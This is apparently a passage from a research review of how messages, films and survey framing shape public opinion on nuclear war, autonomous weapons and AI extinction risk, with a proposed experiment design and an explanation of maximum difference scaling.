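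Support for a freeze, the main policy question, also had little room to grow. Overpeck notes that as many as eight in ten Americans already supported one by 1982. The film therefore can't show whether a vivid story would change policy views on a subject where most people haven't formed an opinion.

Nuclear war may be a poor comparison for AI extinction because it was already concrete. Viewers in 1983 knew about Hiroshima, and some remembered it. Trippenbach and colleagues think memories of wartime bombing gave the film its influence. If they are right, a film about AI would have much less to build on.

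But knowing about Hiroshima had not given most people a concrete picture of nuclear war. When Fiske and colleagues asked people to describe one, the answers contained about twice as much abstract content as concrete detail. They also included more about ruined buildings than about people, whereas Hiroshima survivors talk almost entirely about human suffering. One American answered, "Death. Destruction. Chaos. Survival. Hiroshima." Fiske classes this as relatively abstract, although it names the city. The film could therefore still add detail, and people's expectations did become bleaker.

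A 1970 study of a film about the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki found a similar pattern. Viewers became more anxious and less keen to survive a nuclear war, but their policy preferences did not change. Although the film showed footage of real events, it did not have the political effect that campaigners hoped *The Day After* would have.

The objection is stronger on whether the danger is real. After Hiroshima, nobody needed persuading that a bomb could destroy a city. A film about AI extinction would have to make the danger vivid and also convince viewers that it was possible.

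### What the successful messages had in common

Information changed views most when it gave people a consideration they had overlooked and the next question depended on it. The reminder about humanity's future is the clearest example. Nuclear winter is a weaker example, but it still fits, because only 3% of Britons and 8% of Americans in Ingram's survey said they had a good understanding of it from recent media, and the famine it could cause is an obvious reason to oppose a nuclear strike. Coleman's lesson on probability was also new to many people, but they had to work out for themselves what it implied about extinction.

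Several of the more effective climate exercises also asked people to do something with the information. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 interventions on 7,624 Americans. Participants' intentions to act rose most when they imagined themselves in a bad future that climate action could have prevented, and wrote about it. Imagining a fictional character in that future had a smaller effect. Writing a letter to a child came a close second and also made people more willing to share news and petitions.

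None of the exercises that focused mainly on the future made climate change feel psychologically closer, so a sense of closeness doesn't explain these results. Imagining oneself in the bad future did increase fear, anger and perceived risk. Facts about carbon footprints convinced people that changing their habits would help, but did not make them intend to change them.

Fear therefore seems to have helped in Sinclair's experiment and hurt in Vlasceanu's. One possible reason is that Sinclair and colleagues presented the bad future as preventable, while the frightening text in Vlasceanu's experiment dwelt on how bad things could get. Another is that Sinclair's experiment only asked people what they intended to do, which took no effort, while Vlasceanu's required them to search through pages of numbers to plant trees. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving some people one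 kind of frightening message and some the other, then giving everyone the same tedious task.

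## What changes public opinion about autonomous weapons?

Most people say they oppose autonomous weapons when a survey describes them in a sentence or two. In December 2020 the polling company Ipsos surveyed people in 28 countries and found that 62% opposed the use of such weapons, 21% were in favour and 17% were unsure, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021). Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign that commissioned the poll. Opposition varies between countries. In Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2018), Indians were in favour by 50% to 37% and Israelis were evenly split.

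Public opinion about autonomous weapons can change a great deal when people learn, for example, that a weapon protects soldiers, hits fewer civilians or is already in a rival's army. Most experiments have tested reasons to accept the weapons, so researchers know more about what raises support than about what lowers it.

### The dispute between Carpenter and Horowitz

The laws of war include a passage called the Martens Clause, which appeals to "the dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule applies. In 2012 Human Rights Watch cited it in arguing for a ban on autonomous weapons. Carpenter (2013), in *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons*, tested whether the public was repelled by them. In the survey, 1,000 Americans were told that several nations were developing weapons that could make targeting and firing decisions "without a human in the loop", and were asked how they felt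 about the trend towards using them in war. Of these, 55% were opposed, most of them strongly, and 26% were in favour.

Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers and described the results in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Many of the 18% who were unsure leaned towards caution. One wrote, "Sounds like too much room for error. Or the terminator in real life." Supporters most often said the weapons would protect American troops. Yet military personnel, veterans and their families were more opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops were the most opposed.

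In an experiment published in 2016, political scientist Michael Horowitz tested whether context changed Americans' support for autonomous weapons. Without any context, 48% of participants opposed the weapons and 38% supported them. Other participants read that the military would use the weapons either to protect American ships and bases from attack or to attack, and that the weapons either were or were not more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that opposition depended on context and that it was too early to say the weapons violated the public conscience.

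Even without the added context, Horowitz found more support than Carpenter had, possibly because their questions differed. Carpenter asked about using the weapons in war and mentioned "several nations", while Horowitz asked whether the United States should develop them. A person might want their own country to have a weapon but dislike a world in which everybody uses it. Horowitz also used a convenience sample, whose participants were easy to recruit but did not represent the population.

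In *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), Carpenter objected that Horowitz had given participants only reasons to approve of autonomous weapons. They were not told that the weapons might kill civilians, malfunction or make wars more likely, although respondents to the earlier survey had raised such worries unprompted. Carpenter compared the experiment to asking people about torture after telling them that a bomb is about to go off and that torture works. Some will approve of torture in that case, but this doesn't show that they have no moral objection to it.

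Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that the aim had been to find out how political arguments might change opinion, not to measure the public conscience directly. Carpenter had already found opposition to autonomous weapons, so Horowitz left out a version in which they were worse than the alternatives, suspecting that it would increase that opposition. Horowitz also pointed out that someone who opposes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too, so answers to Carpenter's question don't show whether autonomy was a reason for the opposition.

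Scenarios can create a similar problem. Millar and Moon's *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance* illustrates this with an imaginary question about whether the government should use "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. People could answer without knowing what a phased cyclotron is, because they have a view on terrorism. In the same way, support for a robot that protects troops may mostly reflect a wish to protect troops.

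Carpenter's survey is a better guide to how people react before anyone has tried to persuade them. Horowitz's shows how opinion might move once a government starts making its case, but not how it would move if opponents replied. Neither Carpenter nor Horowitz asked people to compare autonomous weapons with ordinary ones, which is the most direct way to find out how much the autonomy matters.

### "Killer robots" and science fiction

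Campaigners call autonomous weapons "killer robots" to attract attention, but more frightening wording had no effect on the results of Carpenter's 2013 survey. The survey randomly assigned some people to read about "robotic weapons" and a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons", and others to read about "lethal robots" and the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots".

Millar and Moon suggest that the word "killer" may have had little emotional force in a campaign's name. The label "killer robot" also probably added little because everyone had just read that the weapons choose their own targets and fire without human involvement. It could still matter in a headline, where readers see it without an explanation.

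Science fiction might influence people more slowly, by shaping what they imagine when they hear about an armed robot. Kevin Young and Carpenter tested its effect on the debate over a ban in a survey experiment described in Good Authority, a political science publication. They answered "Yes and No" in the title of the resulting paper. People who had seen more of the frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons, but this doesn't show that the films changed their minds, because people who already distrust machines may enjoy such films more or remember them better.

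### What if the machine makes fewer mistakes?

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, asked 999 Americans to choose between a drone whose human pilot decides what to hit and one whose computer program decides, a comparison missing from the earlier surveys. Participants read about an imaginary United Nations operation against the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria, in which a commander has learned of a suspected training camp in a village. All of them read that the strike might kill civilians by mistake, then said which drone the commander should use.

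Each participant read one of five randomly assigned versions of the story. The control version gave no figures for the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. In the others, either the two drones were equally risky or the remote-controlled one was riskier, and one version added that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths. Rosendorf and colleagues give the control group's figure as 7%. The other percentages in the table are approximations calculated from their published odds ratios.

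| What people read | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| No information on the size of the risk | 7% |
| Both drones carry the same risk | 13% |
| Same risk, and officers are accountable | 16% |
| The remote-controlled drone is somewhat riskier | 61% |
| The remote-controlled drone is much riskier | 66% |

The jump from 13% to 61% is far larger than almost any effect of reading about AI extinction. This is partly because people had to choose one of two options, so a modest change in how they weighed them could change many people's choices. They also read that the autonomous drone would now be less likely to kill innocent people, which is a strong reason to switch.

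People seem to assume that machines make more mistakes. When Rosendorf and colleagues gave the control version to another 300 Americans, they estimated the risk at about 55% on average for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. But this can't be the only reason for people's reluctance, because about 87% still wanted a human to choose the target when the text said that the risks were equal. About a third still did when the human pilot was much more likely to hit civilians.

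Some participants objected on principle, saying that killing "needs to be done by human hands". Others said that a computer would feel no compassion or would not care who the target was. Opposition based on concern about error is therefore easier to change, but some people still object for more basic reasons even when the machine is more accurate.

Information about accountability made no clear difference. The gap between 13% and 16% could easily be due to chance, and a larger follow-up also found no effect. In that follow-up, 57% of participants thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone. But only eight of the 216 people in the original control group mentioned responsibility when they explained their choice.

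Rosendorf and colleagues measured concern about dignity rather than varying it in the experiment. A month later, they asked the same people questions such as whether even terrorists should be treated with dignity and whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans. Among the 836 who replied, those more concerned about dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but the link was not statistically significant among those who had read that the human pilot was more error-prone. This is weaker evidence than the results on risk, because people who care about dignity may differ from others in many ways. The question about only humans killing humans is also close to asking about autonomous weapons directly, so some connection was almost inevitable.

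Among opponents of autonomous weapons in the 2020 Ipsos poll, about 66% said that the weapons would cross a moral line, 53% that they would be unaccountable and 42% that they might malfunction. Malfunction was the least common of these three reasons, yet information about error had the largest effect on which drone people chose. One possible explanation is that people object morally both to letting machines kill and to killing civilians, and the drone story made them choose between the two.

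Rosendorf and colleagues predict that the public will support autonomous weapons if they prove better than humans at identifying targets, but the experiment doesn't quite show this. Participants who wanted neither drone still had to pick one, so choosing the autonomous drone did not mean approving of it. They also had to take the risk figures as given, whereas in a real war people would probably dispute an army's claims about accuracy. Carpenter's complaint about one-sided scenarios also applies, because no version presented the autonomous drone as the riskier one.

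Risk information also affects opinion outside the United States. *Mind over Metal* reports a preregistered experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. Overall support was higher in China than in the other three.

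They also varied the enemy, which was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Earlier experiments had mostly used terrorists as the enemy, and Millar and Moon had warned that this could make people angry enough to support almost any weapon. The type of enemy had no significant effect, which eases that worry but doesn't remove it, because an aggressive state might make people angry too.

### When other countries build them

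Some people who oppose developing autonomous weapons support it if other countries do so first. In spring 2025 the polling company Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the United States should develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 39% were in favour and 48% opposed. When asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% opposed. The share who strongly supported development roughly doubled to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons*.

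A 2018 survey of American internet users by Brookings, a research institute in Washington, found almost the same shift. Support for developing AI for warfare was 30% in general and 45% if adversaries were already doing so. The gain was 15 points, compared with 14 in the 2025 survey, although the two surveys started from different levels of support.

Neither result appears to come from random assignment, so demand effects may explain part of the shift. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, DiGiuseppe and colleagues ran an experiment within a survey of 2,500 Americans and found that learning rivals were already developing such weapons did raise support.

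Learning that allies were developing autonomous weapons also raised support. Fear of attack can't easily explain this, since an ally's weapons are not aimed at America. Perhaps people take an ally's decision as a sign that the weapons are useful or acceptable, or conclude that they will be built anyway. Any mention of foreign programmes may also remind people of military competition. Fear of China may therefore not fully explain the effect of a story about China's weapons.

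Reminding Americans that another country might build autonomous weapons first may be enough to change their opinion, because many already see foreign AI as a threat. In the Gallup poll, 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. These people had probably already thought of another country building the weapons first, but the question made them consider it when deciding what their own government should do.

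Someone could consistently support a treaty banning autonomous weapons and still want their own country to have them if its rivals do. DiGiuseppe and colleagues found that competition from other countries did not change support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 74% of respondents wanted the United States to work towards an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

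The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation also asked people to judge arguments for and against a treaty. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against it convincing, including the warning that it could give an advantage to enemies who used the weapons anyway. Between 74% and 81% found the arguments in favour convincing, such as the risk of the weapons getting out of control. At least a third of people were therefore convinced by arguments on both sides, and their answer to a poll could easily depend on which argument they heard last or remember at the time.

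### Seeing AI as risky and still supporting its military use

A text about autonomous weapons might also affect people differently depending on what they already think of AI. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries in January 2026, weeks before the war in Iran drew attention to AI-assisted targeting. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how appropriate six military uses of AI were. The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

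People were generally more accepting than the polls on autonomous weapons suggest. In every country they preferred the uses that did not involve killing, and they rated the fully autonomous system that destroys enemy units lowest. Even so, its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain (3.89). The question asked whether using a defensive system was appropriate, which may sound more acceptable than using autonomous weapons "in war", the phrase in the 2018 Ipsos poll.

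Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw AI as risky to be less supportive of its military use, but found the opposite. The table shows how much higher support was, on average, for each additional point on several other seven-point scales. The analysis held the other attitudes, age, gender and education constant.

| Attitude | Difference in support for military AI |
|---|---|
| AI is beneficial for society | +0.45 |
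| Military force is sometimes necessary | +0.17 |
| AI is risky for society | +0.10 |
| International rules and cooperation work | +0.10 |
| Machines should never decide to kill | −0.01 |

The last result is consistent with people objecting to machines killing. When Jungherr and colleagues looked only at the fully autonomous lethal system, people who objected to machines making life-and-death decisions were clearly less supportive of it. Their objection didn't extend to AI that reads satellite images or recommends evacuation routes. But people who saw AI as risky were more supportive even of the fully autonomous system.

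These are correlations, so they don't show that making people more afraid of AI would make them support its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people think their own country needs AI because it is powerful and dangerous, which would fit the effect of learning about rivals. They also suggest that a high risk rating may mean only that someone considers AI important, which would explain why the same person might see both large benefits and risks.

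The same pattern could arise if some people tend to agree with whatever a survey says. They would give high ratings to AI's risks, its benefits and its military uses, even if their opinions on these were unrelated. The positive result for confidence in international rules, which Jungherr and colleagues had also expected to be negative, is consistent with this. The same tendency could hide part of the link between objecting to machines that kill and opposing military AI. An experiment that raised some participants' concern about AI and then asked everyone about its military uses would avoid the problem.

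The measure of risk combines job losses, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence, so it can't show whether fear of extinction in particular is linked to more or less support for military AI.

Jungherr and colleagues argue that everyday experience of AI may influence views on its military use more than fears of killer robots do. However, their survey measured opinions about AI's benefits, not experience of using it. Older evidence also suggests that experience may not be enough to increase support for autonomous weapons. *Adopting AI* (2023) used American surveys from 2018 and 2020 to compare attitudes to self-driving vehicles, robotic surgery, cyber defence and autonomous weapons. People who were more familiar with AI were more supportive of all of these except autonomous weapons.

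A researcher testing whether an article about autonomous weapons affects other fears must choose the article carefully. A story about a drone that mistakes a family for insurgents could make readers afraid of machines. A story about a Chinese drone programme may make them more afraid of China and want their own country to build the same thing. A story about a system that shoots down incoming missiles might make them approve of military AI. The researcher should also ask what readers fear, because someone who trusts AI and someone who fears a rival's AI can give the same answer when asked whether they support autonomous weapons.

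## Does thinking about autonomous weapons or other concrete harms change views on extinction?

Nobody knows yet, because no published experiment seems to have given people a text, a question or a film about autonomous weapons and then measured their concern about AI causing human extinction. Nobody seems to have tested *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 campaign film in which tiny drones hunt down senators and students, in this way either.

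The indirect evidence is weak, and most of it suggests that any effect would be small. In one small experiment, reading an article about AI programs talking among themselves made people see AI as more of an existential threat, which gives some support to the idea that concern about other AI issues can spread to extinction. People who worry about one AI danger also tend to worry about others, but that doesn't show that one worry causes another. There is hardly any evidence that thinking about concrete harms makes people less worried about extinction, though few researchers have looked for it.

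### The closest experiments

The study closest to a direct test concerns social media rather than weapons. *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception* reports an experiment in which 170 Americans were randomly assigned to read a short article about either platforms where AI programs post and reply to each other without people, or human-centred uses of AI. The experiment took place soon after the launch of Moltbook, an early AI-only platform, when participants still knew little about such sites.

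People who had read about the AI-only platforms rated AI a greater existential threat and reported more anxiety about AI in general. Most of the difference came from people who used AI tools heavily.

With about 85 people in each group, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Significant differences found in studies this small are usually overestimates, because smaller estimates would not have reached significance. The result for heavy users is even less certain because it depends on dividing the 170 people further. Part of the difference between the groups may also have come from the comparison article lowering its readers' concern.

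The article wasn't really about a harm either, because nobody gets hurt when chatbots talk to each other. But it showed readers AI acting without people, which is what many warnings about extinction describe. A story about an autonomous weapon might have a similar effect on readers who notice that the machine acts alone, but probably less on those who see only a more accurate missile.

Hoes and Gilardi collected data on a closely related question, whether reading about immediate AI harms changes views on extinction. In each of their three studies, one group read headlines about immediate harms, and everyone rated existential risks afterwards. The article charts these ratings for all four groups in Study 3, but its main text gives no figure for the effect of the immediate-harm headlines.

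The data are public, so another researcher could calculate that effect. Study 3 had about 1,200 people in each group, enough to detect a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations. The best comparison would again be with the people who read about AI's benefits. The result might not apply to weapons, though, because the article's examples of immediate harm are things like bias, misinformation and job losses.

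In Study 1, extinction headlines also made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. That is a natural inference, since an AI that could wipe out humanity could presumably also spread lies or take jobs. Reading about immediate harms may not have the same effect on views about extinction. An AI that can cause immediate harm can't necessarily cause extinction, since a program that screens job applicants unfairly may be incapable of anything worse.

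Field's experiment with AI experts roughly tested whether reading about the dangers of other technologies affects concern about AI, because the reading by Bill Joy is mostly about those dangers. The reading had no significant effect, but the study was too small to conclude much from this.

Two other experiments varied how AI's dangers were presented but included no questions about extinction. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, showed some Americans pictures of menacing AIs from films, then asked about developing, funding and banning AI. In April 2026, Zhang (2026) presented AI's risks to 635 Chinese adults as either visible or invisible and measured their fear of AI. The public description of the data, *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, explains the design but gives no results.

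### Hints from arguments, wording and a pilot

In the polls by AI Impacts, an argument about "catastrophic tools" was among the three that most raised people's estimates of the likelihood of extinction or disempowerment. *Argument for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) discusses the possibility that AI could help people obtain extremely destructive technologies, such as biological weapons. The argument's success might suggest that arguments about weapons can persuade people to be concerned about extinction.

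However, the poll presented the autonomous weapons argument as a reason AI might threaten humanity. In a test of spillover, people would read only about the weapons and make the connection to extinction themselves. The other two top-ranked arguments concerned humans with bad goals and the speed of change, so people may have responded to the idea of human activity getting out of hand rather than to weapons. The ranking is also uncertain because so few people read each argument.

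The word "robots" may bring physical machines, including armed ones, to mind more readily than "AI" does. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) tested whether the word changes opinions by asking 2,000 Americans whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" (chosen at random) required careful management. On a scale from −2 to 2, agreement averaged 1.49 for "AI" and 0.09 less for "robots" (95% confidence interval for the difference about −0.19 to 0.01). The word "robots" therefore did not make people noticeably more cautious, and it may have made them slightly less so.

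The choice of term did change what people had in mind. In another part of the survey, participants picked out the products that use "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics". According to GovAI's appendix, their choices depended on the term for nine of the ten products, including drones that need no human controller. People can therefore picture different machines and still want the same amount of caution. This is very weak evidence about autonomous weapons, because more than 80% of Americans already agreed that the technology needed careful management, which left little room for an increase, and because many robots are household machines such as vacuum cleaners.

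YouGov made several changes to a poll about AI ending the human race and got almost the same answers, with 18% of Americans very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. The two polls were not a randomised experiment, but the similar results give some reason to doubt that a passing cue would change opinions about extinction much.

One small pilot surveyed 42 members of an online community that follows AI closely. About half of them first imagined being the president of the United States during a military crisis. In the scenario, China's AI was rapidly improving itself and would soon control China's military, and advisers recommended an immediate strike. Of this group, 38% approved the strike.

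All participants estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China over the next 100 years. Estimates were 5 to 9 percentage points higher among those who had read about the crisis. For example, they put the chance of a mutual pause in AI development at 19%, compared with 13% in the other group. A combined test of the four questions gave a p-value of 0.04.

The pilot provides almost no evidence about spillover from autonomous weapons. Participants did not rate the risk of extinction. They might have expected more cooperation because AI now seemed more dangerous, or just because they had been thinking about relations with China. An AI taking command of a country's armed forces is also much closer to a loss-of-control scenario than a single drone is.

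### Do worries about AI rise and fall together?

People who worry about one AI danger usually worry about the others too. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes research and tools on reasoning. Participants rated their concern about 16 possible AI problems from 0 to 4. Autonomous weapons ("slaughterbots") ranked sixth and superintelligence ranked thirteenth.

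All the correlations between the 16 concerns were positive, meaning that people who were more worried about one tended to be more worried about the others. The average correlation was 0.48, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. Travis M. also ran a factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people answer in similar ways. A single factor accounted for about half of the variation in answers, which suggests that people have a general level of concern about AI.

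Hoes and Gilardi also ran a factor analysis but found that existential and immediate risks formed separate factors. Both results can be true because distinct factors can still be correlated.

Suppose a survey has four questions about existential risks and four about immediate ones. Answers correlate at 0.7 within each kind and 0.3 between kinds. One general factor then accounts for 54% of the variation, much as in the Clearer Thinking survey, but a second factor, which separates the existential questions from the immediate ones, accounts for another 24%. The same survey can therefore show both that people have a general level of concern and that they distinguish between the two kinds of risk.

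Clearer Thinking's survey was also poorly suited to finding an existential factor. A factor needs several similar questions, and only the question about superintelligence clearly concerned a threat to humanity, though one about giving up control to AI perhaps came close. The two surveys also measured different things. Clearer Thinking asked how concerned people were, while Hoes and Gilardi asked about capability, likelihood and impact. Someone can think job losses are much more likely than extinction and still be very concerned about both.

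Neither result shows that making people worry about weapons would make them worry about extinction. A person who distrusts technology companies may worry about both without either worry causing the other. Some people also tend to choose high numbers on any scale, which would make their answers to both questions high. In Clearer Thinking's survey, people who described themselves as more spiritual were more concerned about autonomous weapons (a correlation of 0.25) and superintelligence (0.20). If this were the only link between the two worries, their correlation would be only 0.05 (0.25 × 0.20), but many such traits together could produce a much larger one.

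These positive correlations also compare different people, so they don't rule out displacement, where thinking about one danger reduces a person's concern about another. Someone who worries more than their neighbours about every AI danger could still worry less about superintelligence after reading about drones.

Even if concern about weapons does increase concern about extinction, a short text about weapons would probably have only a small effect on concern about extinction. If this causal effect explained the whole correlation of 0.48, a story that raised concern about weapons by 0.20 standard deviations would raise concern about extinction by 0.48 × 0.20, or about 0.10 standard deviations, which only a large experiment could detect.

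Clearer Thinking's survey contains a crude test of whether thinking about autonomous weapons raises concern about superintelligence. Each participant saw the 16 problems in a random order, so about half rated autonomous weapons before superintelligence. If there is such an effect, that half should have rated superintelligence higher than the other half did. The published report doesn't include this comparison, and with about 200 people in each half, it would reliably detect only a difference of 0.28 standard deviations or more. Most people would also have read about several other AI harms before rating superintelligence, and only about 25 would have rated it immediately after weapons.

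In the survey's one planned experiment, half the participants read a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the rest also read a longer description with examples, such as autonomous drones in Ukraine. The longer descriptions raised average concern by only 0.14 points on the five-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. More vivid descriptions therefore had little effect on people who already knew what the dangers were. But everyone read at least a sentence about autonomous weapons, so the experiment can't show how a reminder affects people who weren't thinking about them.

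### Which objections could a weapons story answer?

People's reasons for rejecting the 2023 extinction statement give some idea of whom a story about an autonomous weapon might persuade. In Rethink Priorities' original survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The table shows people's main reasons for disagreeing in a follow-up with a new sample. Some people gave more than one reason.

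| Objection | Share of those who disagreed | What a weapons story could do |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | Probably little, and the weapon might become one of those problems |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | Little, unless it explains how everyone could die |
| AI isn't a threat yet | About a fifth | Show that AI can already kill people |
| AI will stay under our control | 8.8% | Weaken the objection if the weapon malfunctions, or strengthen it if the weapon follows orders |
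| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5% | Answer the objection directly |

A story about autonomous weapons is most useful against the least common objection, which was that AI is not sophisticated or autonomous enough to do harm. A machine that finds and kills its own target is a clear counterexample. The story is less useful against the claim that AI is not a threat yet. People who said this often added that other dangers were more urgent, and they could still believe that after accepting that a drone had killed someone.

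At most about a third of those who disagreed, or about 9% of all Americans, thought that AI was not a threat yet, would stay under control or could not cause harm. If a story changed the minds of one in ten of these people, agreement with the statement would rise by about one percentage point. The story might also affect people who had no opinion, or make those who already agreed more worried. People's stated reasons may not be what keeps them from agreeing.

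The most common objections concern priorities and whether extinction is possible at all. To answer them, a story would need to connect one weapon to the death of everyone. Some people already make a similar connection. When Field asked AI experts about the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one said it was the idea that the risk comes from rogue AI. This expert was more worried about harms that build up slowly, such as autonomous weapons leading to more military confrontation. Another said the most pressing risk was not evil AI but "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". A story about autonomous weapons might make the first expert more worried about catastrophe but lead the second only to blame the manufacturer.

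Connecting AI to nuclear war might change views on extinction more than describing a single drone would. YouGov found that 66% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, compared with 46% for AI. A story about AI in charge of nuclear missiles would build on an existing fear, and readers would not need an explanation of how so many people could die. But its effect would be harder to interpret, because readers might become more worried about nuclear weapons without changing their view of AI.

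### An experiment that could settle the question

An experiment on autonomous weapons should also include a second concrete AI harm, to show whether weapons have any special effect. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of four short news stories:

- An autonomous drone selects and kills people in a village.
- An AI program wrongly stops thousands of families' welfare payments.
- A drone kills people in a village after a human pilot selects them.
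- An AI program helps a warehouse to sort parcels.

The two drone stories should be identical except for who selects the targets. The parcel story is the neutral comparison, and it mentions AI so that the mention alone doesn't explain a difference in responses. Researchers should write several versions of each story, because otherwise the result might depend on a detail of one text. None of the stories should mention extinction.

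Participants would rate how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and how much they worry about that and about an unrelated danger such as a flood. They would give these ratings a week or two before reading and again just afterwards. Questions about autonomous weapons should come last, because asking them earlier would remind every group of weapons. They are still worth including because Jungherr and colleagues found that seeing AI as risky and supporting its military use can go together.

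Two other measures would help to explain any effect. Participants could choose an article to read next, which would show whether reading about drones had drawn their attention away from extinction, even if their worry had not changed. They could also write a description of what an AI system is doing in a picture. Hou and colleagues used a similar task and found that people described a chatbot in more human terms after reading about AI's dangers. If reading about an autonomous drone has the same effect, readers may have started to think of AI as something that acts for itself.

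The table shows what each theory predicts for answers about extinction, compared with the people who read about parcels.

| Theory | Autonomous drone | Welfare program | Human-piloted drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon makes AI that kills easier to imagine | Likelihood and worry rise | Little change | No change |
| Any AI harm makes AI seem more dangerous | Likelihood and worry rise | Likelihood and worry rise | No change |
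| A bad mood makes everything seem riskier | Both rise, as do ratings for floods | Both rise, as do ratings for floods | Both rise, as do ratings for floods |
| People have a limited stock of worry | Worry falls, likelihood stays the same | Worry falls, likelihood stays the same | Worry falls, likelihood stays the same |
| Extinction looks fanciful beside a real AI harm | Likelihood falls | Likelihood falls | Little change |
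| People keep the dangers separate | No change | No change | No change |

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect that the researchers want to detect. For a comparison between two groups, the usual formula is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 16 ÷ d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% cut-off for significance, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The 2 is there because chance affects the averages of both groups.

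Detecting an effect of 0.20 would require about 400 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.10, roughly the largest that the correlation between worries would suggest, would require four times as many, or about 1,600 per group and 6,400 in all.

This matters most for the comparison between the autonomous drone and the welfare program. If the drone raised concern by 0.10 and the welfare program raised it by 0.05, the difference would be only 0.05, and detecting it would take about 6,400 people in each group. An experiment with 1,600 per group could show that the drone story had an effect but might not show that weapons mattered more than other AI harms.

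Asking the extinction questions beforehand as well would reduce these sample sizes, by roughly half if people's earlier and later answers correlated at 0.7. The researchers could then assign more people to the groups that read about the drone and the welfare program.

An estimate of zero would also be informative. With 1,600 people per group, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.07 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, even without adjusting for participants' earlier answers. The researchers could then be fairly confident that one such story does not change average concern about extinction by more than that.

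The same people should answer the extinction questions again two to four weeks later, without rereading the story. Any priming effect should have faded by then. If a quarter of them dropped out, the researchers would need to start with about 8,500 people to keep 1,600 per group.

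## Do concrete harms move people to act more than extinction does?

Campaigners want people to act on AI, for example by signing a petition or writing to a politician, but worried people often don't. Several organisations have therefore tested which messages people find most motivating. Extinction came last in both of the main tests that compared it with several concrete harms, one American and one British. The last-placed message may still have an effect, but the American test can't show whether reading about extinction makes people more likely to act than reading nothing.

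### The Seismic message test

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would make them most likely to take action. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly picked messages, and the person chose the most and the least compelling.

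Among the themes tested, jobs ranked first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, and existential risk scored lowest. Autonomous weapons were not among the themes, so the test provides little evidence about them.

The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

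### How maximum difference scaling works

Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Unlike a rating scale, it forces people to choose between the messages.

In this invented example, 100 people each see the same four messages once. A message's score is the number of people who chose it as most compelling minus the number who chose it as least compelling.

| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
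|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Children | 35 | 10 | +25 |
| Weapons | 15 | 30 | −15 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −40 |

When there are too many messages for one question, researchers show different sets of four and divide each message's score by the number of times it appeared. They can also fit a statistical model to the same choices.

Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores in the table add up to zero. At least one message must score zero or below, even if all four are excellent. A message's score also depends on the other messages it is compared with. If the researchers replaced jobs and children with two dull messages about copyright, 35 people might choose extinction as most compelling and 15 as least. Its score would rise from −40 to +20 without anyone becoming more worried about extinction.

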